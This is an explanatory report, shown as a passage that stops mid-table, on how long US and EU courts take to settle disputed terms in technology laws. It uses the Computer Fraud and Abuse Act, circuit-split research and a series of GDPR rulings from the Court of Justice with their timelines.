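# How Long Courts Take to Settle the Disputed Terms of Technology Laws

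## What counts as settling a law, and when the clock starts

Technology laws often depend on a few words whose meaning the legislature left open, and years can pass before a court with the power to settle that meaning does so. The US *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986*, enacted that October, is an extreme example. It set penalties for people who access a computer in a way that "exceeds authorized access". Until the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Van Buren v. United States* (No. 19-783) on 3 June 2021, it was uncertain whether those words covered someone who looked up information they were allowed to see, but for a prohibited purpose.

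Congress defined exceeding authorized access as using permitted access to get or change information that the person is "not entitled so to obtain or alter". But the definition depends on "entitled", which Congress did not define, and federal appeals courts interpreted the definition in opposite ways for more than a decade.

Courts may take similarly long to settle newer laws. The European Union adopted its AI Act in 2024, and legislators in California and New York passed laws in 2025 on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. Firms covered by these laws want to know when courts will settle what the terms mean. Older technology laws are the best evidence available, but only if the wait is measured the same way for each law.

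In this report, a disputed provision is a clause that regulated parties, regulators or courts read differently, where the choice of reading changes what somebody must do or pay. An authoritative interpretation is a ruling on what the provision means by the court whose reading of that law is final. Many vague clauses never become disputed provisions, because everyone affected reads them the same way or nobody has enough at stake to argue.

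### Why legislatures leave terms open

Some of the openness comes from language itself. The Congressional Research Service (2018) begins its guide to statutory interpretation with a rule that lawyers have debated for decades, "No vehicles in the park." The rule does not specify whether it covers a bicycle, a drone, or a Second World War truck mounted on a pedestal as a memorial. Legislators write for categories of conduct and cannot list everything that will later fall into them.

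Changes in technology make this worse. The 1986 act protected, among other machines, any computer that was one of two or more used in an offence, "not all of which are located in the same State". That wording covered a fairly unusual kind of crime before the Web, but today it would cover a large share of hacking.

Other gaps are deliberate, or at least tolerated. In *Chevron U. S. A. v. Natural Res. Def. Council* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court had to decide whether a "stationary source" of air pollution could mean a whole industrial plant or had to mean each polluting unit inside it. Congress had not answered the question, and the justices could only guess why. Legislators might have wanted the Environmental Protection Agency to use its expertise to strike the balance, or they might never have considered the question at that level of detail. It was also possible that neither side could build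 a coalition, and both "decided to take their chances" with whatever the agency devised.

Gluck and Bressman (2013) surveyed 137 congressional staff members who draft legislation, and 99 percent named the need for consensus as a reason for ambiguity in statutes. Ninety-three percent named the complexity of the issue, 92 percent lack of time, and 91 percent the wish to delegate decisions to agencies. Staff could name every reason that ever applies, so the answers confirm that all four occur but don't show how often each one does, or which of them produced any particular gap.

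In the comments, one respondent said of anything related to technology, "You leave it up to the agency". Another said that drafters are more specific in criminal law. Even so, when Congress wrote a definition in the computer-crime statute, the dispute was over the definition itself. Gluck and Bressman doubt that drafters can often predict which words will cause trouble, and they cite disputes in US courts over "student", "charge" and "percentile".

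Why a law has a gap probably affects how soon a dispute starts. If legislators used vague wording to cover up a disagreement, rival readings exist from the day of the vote, each backed by an organised interest. If nobody foresaw the problem, the clause can go undisputed for years, until a new practice gives people a reason to contest its meaning.

### Which court has the last word

The names of the EU courts are easy to confuse. The Court of Justice of the European Union explains in *About the Court of Justice of the EU* that it consists of two courts, the higher Court of Justice and the lower General Court. The familiar name "European Court of Justice" has never been official.

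National judges apply EU law directly. A judge who cannot tell what an EU provision means can ask the Court of Justice, a step known as a preliminary reference. A national court whose decisions cannot be appealed must ask if the answer is unclear and the case depends on it. The reply is final, and according to *About the Court of Justice*, it binds the court that asked and every other national court with a similar case. The Court of Justice has 27 judges, one from each member state, and must decide every admissible case.

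The General Court mostly hears direct actions, which are suits that companies and individuals bring against acts of EU institutions, such as a decision that imposes a fine. The losing side has two months to appeal to the Court of Justice, and only on questions of law. *About the General Court* reports that litigants appeal about a quarter of its decisions and win about a quarter of those appeals, so appeals succeed against roughly 6 percent of its decisions. That average includes trade-mark and staff disputes. A large technology firm contesting a heavy fine is surely more likely to appeal than the typical litigant, so a General Court judgment against such a firm is a weaker sign that the dispute is over than the average suggests. The General Court now also answers some preliminary references, but in fields such as VAT, customs and air passenger compensation. Questions about privacy or AI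 law still go to the Court of Justice.

The US federal system has 94 district courts, which establish the facts and apply the law to them, and 13 appeals courts above them, according to *Court Role and Structure* by U.S. Courts. Twelve of the appeals courts cover regions called circuits, and the thirteenth takes particular types of case from the whole country. A regional appeals court's rulings bind only the lower courts in its own circuit, so one federal statute can mean different things in California and New York. Lawyers call such a conflict a circuit split.

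The Supreme Court can end a split among the appeals courts but usually has no duty to. It hears about 100 to 150 of the more than 7,000 cases it is asked to review each year, according to U.S. Courts, the federal judiciary's public information service, so the appeals courts have the last word in thousands of others. When the justices decline to take up a split, it remains unresolved. They had earlier declined to take up the one over "exceeds authorized access", as the law professor Paul Ohm notes in *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren*, and the conflict continued.

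State courts are the final arbiters of state statutes, as U.S. Courts' *Comparing Federal & State Courts* explains, and the US Supreme Court does not outrank them on what those statutes mean. The Supreme Court of California therefore has the final say on the terms of California's frontier AI law. In New York, the Court of Appeals has the final say, and the "Supreme Court" is a trial court. Federal judges also hear cases under state laws, but when the state's highest court has not yet ruled on a question, they have to predict how it would rule, and a later state ruling can prove them wrong.

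### Meaning and validity

Litigants ask courts both what a law means and whether it is valid. In the United States, the question of validity is usually whether the law violates the Constitution. In the EU, a national judge can ask the Court of Justice what a provision means "or even whether it is valid", and companies can sometimes ask the General Court to annul an EU act.

A ruling on whether a law is valid need not settle what its terms mean. Suppose a firm argues that a state's AI law compels speech and so breaches the First Amendment. If the firm loses, the law survives, but a disputed term in it may be as unclear as before. If the firm wins, the dispute over the term ends because the law is struck down, and no court has explained the term. Occasionally a court reads a statute narrowly in order to save it, and that judgment answers both questions.

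For a state law, the state's highest court has the final say on what the law means, and the US Supreme Court has the final say on whether the law, read that way, violates the federal Constitution.

Cases about a law's validity can start sooner than cases about what its terms mean. American firms often bring a facial challenge, a suit claiming that a law is invalid on its face, before anyone has enforced it. The first prominent judgment on a new technology law may well come from such a suit, and its date is poor evidence of when the law's terms will become clear.

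### Two clocks

The enactment clock runs from a law's adoption to the authoritative interpretation. The application clock starts on the day the provision begins to bind and stops at the same ruling. The two match when a law takes effect at once, as with "exceeds authorized access," where both ran for 34 years and seven months. EU legislators, however, commonly give firms a period to prepare, so the application clock can run for much less time.

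Article 82 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a good case for comparing them. It gives people a right to compensation for harm from unlawful use of their data. National courts needed to know whether the harm had to reach some level of seriousness to qualify for compensation. The EU adopted the regulation on 27 April 2016, according to the law firm Hausfeld in *Austrian Post*, and it began to apply on 25 May 2018. On 4 May 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that claimants must show damage, but that the damage need not reach any threshold of seriousness, as it announced in *Mere infringement of the GDPR does not give rise to a right* (2023).

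The provision therefore took seven years and one week to settle, counting from enactment, or four years and just over eleven months, counting from when it began to apply. The first figure is 42 percent longer than the second, so anyone who times an EU law from enactment and a US law from application can misjudge which system is slower.

The enactment clock suits someone who reads about a new law today and wants to know when its terms will be clear. The application clock is the fairer measure of how fast disputes move once they can arise, because it excludes the waiting period that legislators chose and no court could shorten. Compensation claims under Article 82, for example, could hardly have reached a judge before the article applied.

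Even the application clock includes much more than the top court's work. According to the judgment in *UI v Österreichische Post AG*, Austria's Supreme Court sent its question to the Court of Justice on 15 April 2021. The law had applied for almost three years by then, and the Court of Justice took a little over two more to rule.

A third possible starting point is the day people began to disagree, which would better capture the time firms spend in doubt. For the computer-crime phrase, it would give a total far below 34 years, since Ohm describes the split that the Supreme Court resolved as more than a decade old. But disagreements have no official date. One lawyer may doubt a clause on the day it passes, while another sees no problem until two appeals courts disagree. Adoption and application dates are written in the law itself, so two people who choose the same one will get the same number.

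For a law that has been amended, the clock starts when the legislature adopted the disputed words. Congress passed its original computer-crime law in 1984 but replaced a longer phrase with "exceeds authorized access" two years later, so the clock for that term starts in 1986.

### The coding rule

Each disputed provision gets one of five codes.

| Code | What has happened | What the clocks show |
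|---|---|---|
| Settled | The court with the last word has decided what the provision means | The full time to that ruling |
| Partly settled | At least two appeals courts have ruled, and all that have ruled agree | A minimum; the clocks are still running |
| Amended | The legislature rewrote the disputed words before such a ruling | A minimum, up to the amendment |
| Overtaken | A court struck the provision down, or some other event removed the question | A minimum, up to that event |
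| Still open | None of the above, including any live circuit split | A minimum, up to the day of the count |

The "partly settled" code exists mainly because of the United States, where the Supreme Court may never take up a question on which appeals courts agree. Firms can usually rely on that agreement, although the Supreme Court can still rule differently. The nearest EU equivalent is a General Court judgment that nobody has appealed, which gets the same code.

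Any case coded as something other than "settled" is censored, meaning that only its minimum duration is known. Estimates of typical delay have to account for these cases. The slowest disputes are the most likely to be unfinished, so leaving out censored cases would make courts look faster than they are.

One article can contain several disputes, and each gets its own code. For example, the 2023 ruling settled whether Article 82 has a threshold of seriousness but left the rules for calculating damages to national courts. Coding a dispute as settled means only that an authoritative ruling exists. Congress can still amend a statute after the Supreme Court has interpreted it, but a later amendment does not erase the earlier settlement date.

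A regulator's guidance does not stop either clock. This was less clear in the United States until 28 June 2024, when the Supreme Court abandoned the doctrine that grew out of *Chevron*. Under that doctrine, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Congressional Research Service, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024), explains that judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may give an agency's view "weight" or "respect", but it does not bind them. Congress can still give an agency discretion over a particular matter, in which case the court checks that the agency stayed within its limits and made a reasoned decision.

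Under the old doctrine, courts sometimes upheld an agency's reading of a law as reasonable without deciding that it was the best one. Such a ruling does not count as an authoritative interpretation, because the agency could later change its reading. The Environmental Protection Agency had done so over "source", and the justices in *Chevron* accepted the change, since an agency's first reading "is not instantly carved in stone".

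When a national court refers a question to the EU's Court of Justice, the European Commission and any member state may submit their views, which the judges consider along with the parties' arguments. The Commission's guidelines on a new law therefore give firms the interpretation of one influential participant, but the Court may interpret the law differently.

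## How a disputed provision reaches a court that can settle it

A disputed provision goes through several steps before a court with the last word can rule on it. The law starts to apply, a regulator enforces it or somebody suffers harm, someone sues, a first court rules, the loser appeals, and the top court takes the case. Most lawsuits end before the last step and leave the provision as unclear as before. In the Austrian compensation case under the GDPR, more than half of the time between the regulation starting to apply and the Court of Justice's ruling had passed before the court received a question.

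### Somebody has to sue

Courts usually wait for a case before they interpret an unclear law, and in the United States private plaintiffs bring most of these cases. *Legislating for Litigation* reports that 67 percent of the civil actions filed in federal district courts in 2017 included a claim under a statute, and that private parties brought over 95 percent of those. They can sue only if the law gives them a private right of action, a rule that lets injured people bring their own cases. Without one, every case has to come from a few officials with limited budgets.

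A plaintiff in a US federal court also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury of their own that the defendant caused and a judgment could remedy. This is hard to show under many technology laws. If a company fails to publish a legally required notice, the people who would have read it usually can't point to any loss. The judge then dismisses the case without deciding what the provision means.

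Settlement removes many more cases. A company facing a large claim under an unclear term can pay to end it without either side having to say how it reads the law. Firms that expect more suits of the same kind have a reason to settle the cases they would probably lose and fight the others, so the rulings are a skewed sample of the disputes. A case can also become moot, leaving the court nothing to decide, for instance because the defendant has dropped the disputed practice.

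In *Stepping on Congress*, Maltzman, Mark and colleagues (2014) investigated why US courts interpret some major laws soon after enactment, others only after years, and some not at all. They found that political conditions at enactment and features of the law itself play a major role. Courts were more likely to address a significant law if Congress had passed it under divided government, when no single party controlled the presidency and both chambers, or if the House and Senate had disagreed. This fits what congressional drafters told Gluck and Bressman about vague wording and the need for consensus. Opposing sides that have to agree on a law may leave more of it open to later dispute. But the finding concerns which laws reach the courts and when, and a law that reaches them early can still wait a long time for a final answer.

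### Two routes to the Court of Justice

In the EU, the route depends on who takes action against a firm. If a national regulator fines the firm, or a customer sues it in a national court, the case stays in the national courts until a judge refers a question to the Court of Justice for a preliminary ruling. The parties can urge the judge to refer a question but can't send one themselves. A trial judge may do so early in the case or not at all.

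National courts differ a good deal in how readily they refer questions to the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the Court's *Statistics concerning the judicial activity of the Court of Justice*, Austrian courts referred 180 questions between 2021 and 2025 and Irish courts referred 52, although Austria has less than twice Ireland's population and many large US technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland.

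If the European Commission or another EU institution made the decision, the firm normally has about two months to bring a direct action in the General Court, and it does not have to wait for a national judge willing to refer the question. A firm that receives a Commission decision can challenge it, but its competitors and users usually have to show that the decision affects them directly and individually.

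The two routes took about the same time in 2025, counting only time in the first EU court to hear the case. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judicial statistics 2025* (2026) gives an average of 16.9 months for preliminary rulings and 16 months for cases in the General Court. The 16-month figure, down from 18.5 the year before, treats 404 nearly identical cases that the General Court closed in December as one case. Counting them separately raises the average to 18.9 months.

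The Court of Justice also publishes its own averages, in months, for earlier years:

| Type of case at the Court of Justice | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary references | 16.7 | 17.3 | 16.8 | 17.2 | 16.9 |
| Appeals, mostly from the General Court | 15.1 | 11.9 | 13.9 | 18.4 | 15.1 |
| Direct actions, mostly against member states | 21.8 | 23.5 | 20.8 | 21.5 | 20.0 |

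The average for references has changed by less than a month in five years, so it is a decent forecast for an ordinary case. A contested question about a new law probably takes longer. The Austrian compensation case took more than 24 months from the national court's order. The Court also has two faster procedures, and in 2025 it answered urgent references in 3.4 months and expedited ones in 7.4. The urgent procedure covers areas such as asylum and detention, so a dispute over a technology law would normally have to qualify for the expedited one.

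Of the 458 references the Court closed in 2025, counting joined cases once, 76 (about one in six) ended without a ruling. This can happen when the parties settle and the national court withdraws its question. The 76 also include any cases the Court passed to the General Court.

At the 2025 averages, a direct action that goes through both EU courts would take about 31 months. That is nearly twice as long as a reference, but a reference comes only after the national stage. Disputes over the EU's recent laws on online platforms have mostly taken the direct route. Of the six new cases about digital markets and services that reached the Court of Justice in 2025, four were appeals and one was a reference. Some early direct actions under those laws moved much faster than the averages.

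Appeals may get slower. The Court of Justice had 246 appeals pending at the end of 2021 and 443 at the end of 2025. It closed 149 in 2025, so the backlog is about three years of work at that pace, although the judges can decide some appeals together in batches. The 15.1-month average covers only finished appeals, not those still pending.

A successful appeal often sends the case back for a new decision. The Court of Justice closed 156 appeals in 2025, overturned the General Court wholly or partly in 24, and sent 19 of those back. The meaning of the provision is settled once the Court has explained it, so both clocks can stop before the firm knows whether it has to pay. From 2021 to 2025 the appellants' success rate was 18 percent, somewhat below the "about a quarter" in the General Court's public description.

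### The first American rulings

A US district judge's reading of a statute binds the parties to the case but no other judge, so firms learn less from a first ruling than headlines usually suggest. It's also hard to say how long a first ruling takes. The U.S. Courts' *United States District Courts — National Judicial Caseload Profile* puts the median civil case at 23.9 months from filing to disposition in a year that ended around March 2025, up from 7.8 months the year before.

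The median time in district courts roughly tripled in a year because judges evidently cleared a large stock of old cases, probably from mass litigation with thousands of near-identical claims. Over the same twelve months, the number of pending civil cases more than three years old fell from 254,940 to 123,829. In the previous five years, the median stayed between 7.8 and 12 months.

That range is no better at forecasting how long a disputed provision will take, because it includes every case that settled quickly or that nobody defended. The median civil case that went to trial took 33.1 months. A judge can often decide what a statute means without a trial, so a first ruling on a disputed term probably takes longer than that range but less than 33.1 months. Some cases take far longer. On 30 June 2026, 26.2 percent of pending civil cases were more than three years old, according to the U.S.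 Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*.

The appeals figures are more useful, since they cover only cases that judges decided on the merits. For the year to 30 September 2025, the U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A* gives a median of 10.2 months from the notice of appeal to the decision in civil and criminal appeals, and 33.6 months from the original filing in the lower court. Briefing takes up much of the appeal, with a median of 6 months before the side defending the judgment files its last brief. Judges typically take 2.9 months after oral argument to issue an opinion. In the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and therefore many technology companies, the medians were 12 months for the appeal and 32 months from the original filing.

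Some statutes let people challenge a federal agency's action directly in an appeals court, skipping the district court. The U.S. Courts' *Table B-4C* lists a median time of 13.7 months for appeals from agencies. Many of those appeals are immigration cases, so the median is a weak guide to how long a challenge to a technology rule would take. Still, a direct challenge could produce an appeals court's interpretation in a little over a year, while an ordinary lawsuit takes almost three.

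The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Court of Appeals* (2026) describes the "law of the circuit" doctrine, under which an appeals court's first published decision by a three-judge panel binds every later panel in that circuit. Only the Supreme Court, Congress, or the circuit itself, usually sitting as a larger group of judges, can change it. If two circuits disagree, neither has to adopt the other's reading, and the conflict can last for decades.

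### Why most circuit splits stay open

Litigants filed 3,856 cases at the Supreme Court in its 2024 term, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the justices heard argument in 73. The federal judiciary's public guide gives much higher figures for both, from a time when the Court was busier. The justices agree to review a case "only for compelling reasons". A circuit split does not guarantee review, because the conflict must also concern an important matter.

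To get a circuit split resolved, the losing party first has to petition the Supreme Court. Rinder (2026), in *Resolving Circuit Splits*, notes that some splits stay open because nobody petitions. The loser may have run out of money, and a company that operates nationwide may prefer an unfavourable rule in one circuit to the risk of the same rule everywhere. Lawyers who do petition have a strong incentive to exaggerate a conflict. Rinder cites research on the Court's 1986 to 1993 terms, in which over half of all petitions alleged a split. The justices' law clerks judged only 14 percent of those splits genuine, and the Court agreed to hear about 16 percent of the cases with a genuine split.

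The best evidence on what happens to a split comes from Beim and Rader (2019), *Legal Uniformity in American Courts*. They started with the quarterly summaries of new splits in a law journal, the *Seton Hall Circuit Review*, and identified every circuit and every case involved in each split that arose between 2005 and 2013. The collection contains 136 splits, with 692 decisions that set a precedent within a circuit and 2,627 later decisions that applied one (Beim and Rader, 2024, *Setting the Supreme Court's Policy Agenda*).

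The Supreme Court resolved 43 of the 136 splits, about a third, within three years after they arose. The other 93 stayed open, and people kept litigating the same questions under different rules in different parts of the country.

Beim and Rader found that a split's chance of resolution does not rise with time, so a conflict in its eighth year is no more likely to be settled soon than a newer one. A firm that has already waited three years therefore has reason to expect a longer wait. Averaging only the resolved splits would understate the time to resolution, because it leaves out the two thirds that were not resolved.

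The Supreme Court was more likely to take up a split when several circuits were considering the question at once and the disagreement was spreading. About a quarter of the splits began with a decision contradicting a line of cases that had been inactive for at least three years, and these seemed less urgent. The Court was also more likely to take up splits that involved many circuits or in which the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, had filed a petition. Dissents in the lower courts and an even division of circuits made no difference.

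In the 2024 article, Beim and Rader also measured how far judges appointed by Democratic and Republican presidents took different sides in 119 of the splits. The Court resolved 58 percent of the most partisan tenth of these splits and 17 percent of the least partisan tenth.

The Court is more likely to resolve splits on some subjects than others. *Which Splits?* cites Beim and Rader's estimate that splits over economic activity were about 31 percent more likely to be resolved than those over criminal procedure, which made up 45 percent of the sample. It also analyses the Court's explanations for taking cases from 1925 to 2022, and finds that justices settling a conflict pay special attention to the meaning of statutes, especially those that apply widely across the economy. A split over a technology law with broad reach might therefore have a better than one-in-three chance of being resolved,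 though nobody has measured this for technology laws on their own.

The three-year limit is less firm than it sounds, because the sample is small, it includes only splits that somebody noticed and wrote up, and researchers could follow the ones from 2013 for just a few years. The split over "exceeds authorized access" was more than a decade old when the Court decided *Van Buren*, and *Which Splits?* mentions another that had lasted twenty-eight years. Late resolutions do happen, but a firm can't count on one. The Court has also been taking fewer cases, so the historical rate of one in three is, if anything, too high for current splits.

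New splits are common. The Congressional Research Service lists 97 appeals court decisions from 2025 that created or widened a split and remained in conflict on 23 July 2026. Criminal law accounts for 28, and privacy, telecommunications and free speech for two each. The previous edition, *The United States Courts of Appeals*, lists 84 from 2024. These counts can't be used to calculate how often splits are resolved, because the researchers choose decisions of interest to Congress and leave out those that a higher ruling has since displaced.

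### What the end of deference changes

While the *Chevron* doctrine lasted, one reasonable agency rule could hold in every circuit, which settled many questions in practice without the Supreme Court. Since *Loper Bright*, appeals courts no longer have to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of a statute, so they have more chances to disagree with each other.

*Loper Bright* probably lengthens the wait for a uniform answer, but it also makes that answer more stable, because an agency can't adopt a new reading once a court has ruled on the best one. The decision reopened the dispute over how US law classifies broadband, which had gone back and forth between administrations for years.

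The size of the effect is uncertain. *Deference Realities* (2026) notes that courts deferred to agencies long before *Chevron*, and that scholars usually divide this earlier history into two periods, one ending in about 1937 and the other in 1984. The ruling also applies only to federal courts interpreting federal statutes, and each state decides how much its courts defer to its agencies.

### When Congress answers first

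Congress can end a dispute by rewriting the provision before the Supreme Court takes it up, but it seldom does. The Congressional Research Service cites a study that found 65 instances between 1990 and 1998 in which Congress passed a law to overrule or confirm an appeals court's decision. That is about seven a year, compared with thousands of published appellate opinions, perhaps partly because members of Congress and their staff find it hard to keep track of so many rulings.

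Supreme Court decisions get more attention. *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) identified 275 decisions that Congress later overrode in whole or in part. Overrides peaked in the 1990s and fell steeply after 1998.

Congress overrides some Supreme Court decisions to rebuke the Court, as it did in 2009 when it passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act to undo a 2007 ruling that had narrowed protection against pay discrimination. Most overrides are routine modernisation. The Copyright Act of 1976 and the Telecommunications Act of 1996 each replaced a body of older law and in the process overrode a number of Supreme Court decisions, often years or decades after the justices had made them. Technology laws would need this routine kind of override as their wording ages, and it is the kind that declined most after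 1998.

Christiansen and Eskridge also found that Congress was more likely to override a decision when the justices were closely divided or had rejected a federal agency's interpretation. Agencies took a visible part in 70 percent of the overrides, and Congress adopted their view in three quarters of those. Judges no longer have to accept reasonable agency readings, so they will presumably reject more of them. Under the older pattern, that should lead to more overrides, but only if Congress still passes them at something like the rate of the 1990s.

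Politics seems to affect the timing of an override more than whether one happens. Hettinger and Zorn (2005), in *Explaining the Incidence and Timing of Congressional Responses*, found that the features of a case do much to determine whether Congress responds at all, while the political make-up of Congress and the Court largely determines when. They also note that most of the Court's interpretations of statutes are final. *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions* argues that members of Congress who dislike a ruling will still avoid an override if they expect the Court to strike it down and leave them with a worse policy than the one they started with.

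## The GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation covers almost every organisation that handles information about people in the EU. An organisation needs a legal ground to use personal data, such as the person's consent, a contract that requires it, or "legitimate interests" that outweigh the person's own. It must collect no more data than its purpose requires, tell people what it does with their data, and let them see and correct it. National regulators can fine a large company up to 4 percent of its worldwide annual turnover. People can complain to a regulator, go to court, or both.

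The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) dates from 27 April 2016 and has applied since 25 May 2018, so every time in this section is about 25 months longer when measured from enactment than from application. The regulation replaced a 1995 directive and kept much of the directive's vocabulary, including "personal data" and "consent", so some of the disputes about it are older than the regulation.

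### Two disputes that predate the law

In 2013 Planet49, a German website, ran a lottery in which entrants saw two checkboxes. The second, which let the company track their browsing with cookies, was already ticked. A federation of consumer organisations sued. The Regional Court in Frankfurt upheld its claim in part, but on appeal the Higher Regional Court decided that the pre-ticked box was acceptable because users would realise they could untick it, according to Law & Religion UK's *CJEU declares pre-checked boxes for cookie consent illegal*.

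Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the Court of Justice of the EU on 5 October 2017 whether leaving a pre-ticked box ticked counts as valid consent, according to the EU court's judgment in *Planet49* (2019). The EU court ruled on 1 October 2019 that it does not, under either the old directive or the GDPR. The German court decided the case itself in May 2020, the National Law Review reports, more than six years after the lottery at issue.

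This was an easy question under the new law, because the GDPR requires a "clear affirmative action" and its preamble specifically rules out pre-ticked boxes. It was harder to say whether people consent freely if they can't enter the lottery without agreeing to advertising. The Court did not decide that question because the German judges had not asked it.

The other early ruling, *Schrems II*, concerned data that Facebook's Irish company sent to the United States. Firms may send data to countries without an approved level of protection if they provide "appropriate safeguards", such as standard contract clauses drafted by the European Commission. Max Schrems, an Austrian lawyer and privacy campaigner, complained that US intelligence agencies could still access the data. The Irish regulator doubted that the clauses could prevent this, because a contract does not bind a foreign government. Facebook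 defended the clauses.

The Irish High Court referred the dispute on 4 May 2018. On 16 July 2020 the Court of Justice held that safeguards for data sent outside the EU must give people protection "essentially equivalent" to what they have in the EU. The Court upheld the standard contractual clauses, but a firm that uses them has to check the other country's law and stop sending data if the protection is inadequate. The Court also struck down Privacy Shield, the Commission decision that had approved transfers to participating US companies.

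Both national courts sent their questions before the GDPR began to apply, so counting from the date of application leaves out part of the wait. Counted that way, the wait was 16 months for consent and just under 26 months for transfers. Both figures are far shorter than the typical wait under a new law.

### Disputes that the GDPR started

The Austrian compensation case is a better guide to how long courts take. Austria's postal company had used an algorithm to guess people's political leanings, and it linked one man to a party he had no sympathy for. He claimed €1,000 for the upset. In May 2023, almost five years after the GDPR began to apply, the Court of Justice ruled that harm need not reach a certain level of seriousness to be compensated.

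The ruling also led to more litigation, because courts had to work out what counts as damage. Böszörmenyi (2025), in *The evolution of GDPR case law*, counts over ten judgments on compensation for non-material harm. Claimants must show that the breach caused the damage, the firm must be at fault, and an apology can sometimes be enough compensation. In September 2025 the Court added in *Quirin Privatbank* that fear or annoyance can count as damage.

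The dispute over personalised advertising involved far more money. Meta combined what people did on Facebook with what they did on other websites and apps to target advertisements. It argued that combining the data was part of the service in its contract with users, or else was justified by its legitimate interests. In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited Meta from combining the data without consent. Meta challenged the order, and the Higher Regional Court in Düsseldorf referred the case on 24 March 2021.

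The Court of Justice largely sided with the authority on 4 July 2023. By then, Meta had changed its stated legal ground more than once. The court held that a firm can rely on a contract to justify using data only if that use is objectively indispensable to the contract's purpose, and that Meta's interest in advertising does not outweigh the interests of users who have not consented. It accepted that people can validly consent even when the firm dominates its market, but said they must be able to refuse and still get an equivalent service, "if necessary for an appropriate fee", a phrase that led to the next dispute.

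In 2019 German regulators fined Deutsche Wohnen, a large landlord, more than €14 million for keeping tenants' data too long. The GDPR tells regulators to consider whether a breach was "intentional or negligent" when they set a fine, but it does not clearly state whether they can fine a firm that was neither. German law also required regulators to trace the offence to a particular manager. Prosecutors argued that the breach alone was enough, while the landlord insisted on fault by an identified person. The higher regional court in Berlin referred both points to the EU Court of Justice on 6 December 2021. On 5 December 2023 the Court of Justice ruled that regulators can fine a company directly, without naming a manager, but only for an intentional or negligent breach.

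In *ILVA*, decided in February 2025, the Court confirmed that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole "undertaking", as competition law defines it, which can mean the entire corporate group. By then regulators had been issuing fines for more than six years without a final ruling on how to calculate the maximum.

The GDPR also restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as refusing a loan. SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency, argued that it only calculated a score and the bank made the decision. A woman who had been refused a loan went to court after the regulator in Hesse took no action against the agency. The administrative court in Wiesbaden was concerned that, on the agency's reading, nobody would have to explain the score, since the agency would have made no decision and the bank usually doesn't know how the score was calculated.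 It referred the case to the Court of Justice on 1 October 2021. On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice held that the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it.

### When coded data are still personal

The GDPR applies only to personal data, so its reach depends on how that term is defined. Organisations often replace names with codes and keep the key, which lawyers call pseudonymisation. On one reading, the coded data remain personal for everybody because somebody can still match the codes to names. On the other, they are personal only for those who have a realistic way of matching them.

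The case that decided this arose from a Spanish bank's collapse. The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency for failing banks, collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed some of them to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, decided that the comments were still personal data when Deloitte held them. The General Court annulled that decision because the EDPS had not examined whether Deloitte could identify anyone.

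On 4 September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that the same data can be personal for the organisation that coded them and anonymous for a recipient who cannot re-identify people. *Signposts From Luxembourg* (2026), a review of the year's judgments by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, describes this as the first explicit ruling to that effect. The Court still overturned the General Court's judgment, because an organisation's duty to tell people who will receive their data depends on whether the organisation itself can identify those people when it collects the data.

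The case fell under a separate regulation for EU institutions, adopted in 2018. Its definition of personal data matches the GDPR's, and the Court interprets the two alike, so the periods measured for the GDPR also end with this ruling.

| Disputed provision | Court that sent the question | Date sent | Ruling | Enactment clock | Application clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid consent (*Planet49*) | German Federal Court of Justice | Oct 2017 | 1 Oct 2019 | 3 years 5 months | 1 year 4 months |
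| Safeguards for data transfers (*Schrems II*) | Irish High Court | May 2018 | 16 July 2020 | 4 years 2 months | 2 years 1 month |
| Threshold for damages (*Österreichische Post*) | Austrian Supreme Court | Apr 2021 | 4 May 2023 | 7 years 0 months | 4 years 11 months |
| Legal ground for personalised advertising (*Meta v Bundeskartellamt*) | Higher Regional Court, Düsseldorf | Mar 2021 | 4 July 2023 | 7 years 2 months | 5 years 1 month |
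| Fault and fines (*Deutsche Wohnen*) | Higher Regional Court, Berlin | Dec 2021 | 5 Dec 2023 | 7 years 7 months | 5 years 6 months |
| Automated decisions (*SCHUFA*) | Administrative Court, Wiesbaden | Oct 2021 | 7 Dec 2023 | 7 years 7 months | 5 years 6 months |
| Pseudonymised data (*EDPS v SRB*) | None (appeal from the General Court) | – | 4 Sept 2025 | 9 years 4 months | 7 years 3 months |

(The clocks show completed months.)

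The Court of Justice took 24 to 27 months from the national court's order to decide each of the six references, well above the average of about 17 months for all references. That time accounts for less than half of the delay in the four disputes that began with the GDPR, because the national courts sent their questions only in 2021, 34 to 42 months after the law began to apply.

### Few rulings, then about two dozen a year

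The yearly totals show the same lag. For *Mapping data protection legal mobilization before the CJEU*, Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou (2025) searched the Court's database for every data-protection judgment from 2014 to 2023. DPcuria, a specialist lawyer's database, also gives dates for later years in its list *All preliminary rulings*.

| Year | Tzanou and Vogiatzoglou | DPcuria, joined cases counted once |
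|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | – |
| 2019 | 7 | – |
| 2020 | 9 | – |
| 2021 | 2 | – |
| 2022 | 12 | 17 |
| 2023 | 23 | 24 |
| 2024 | – | 28 |

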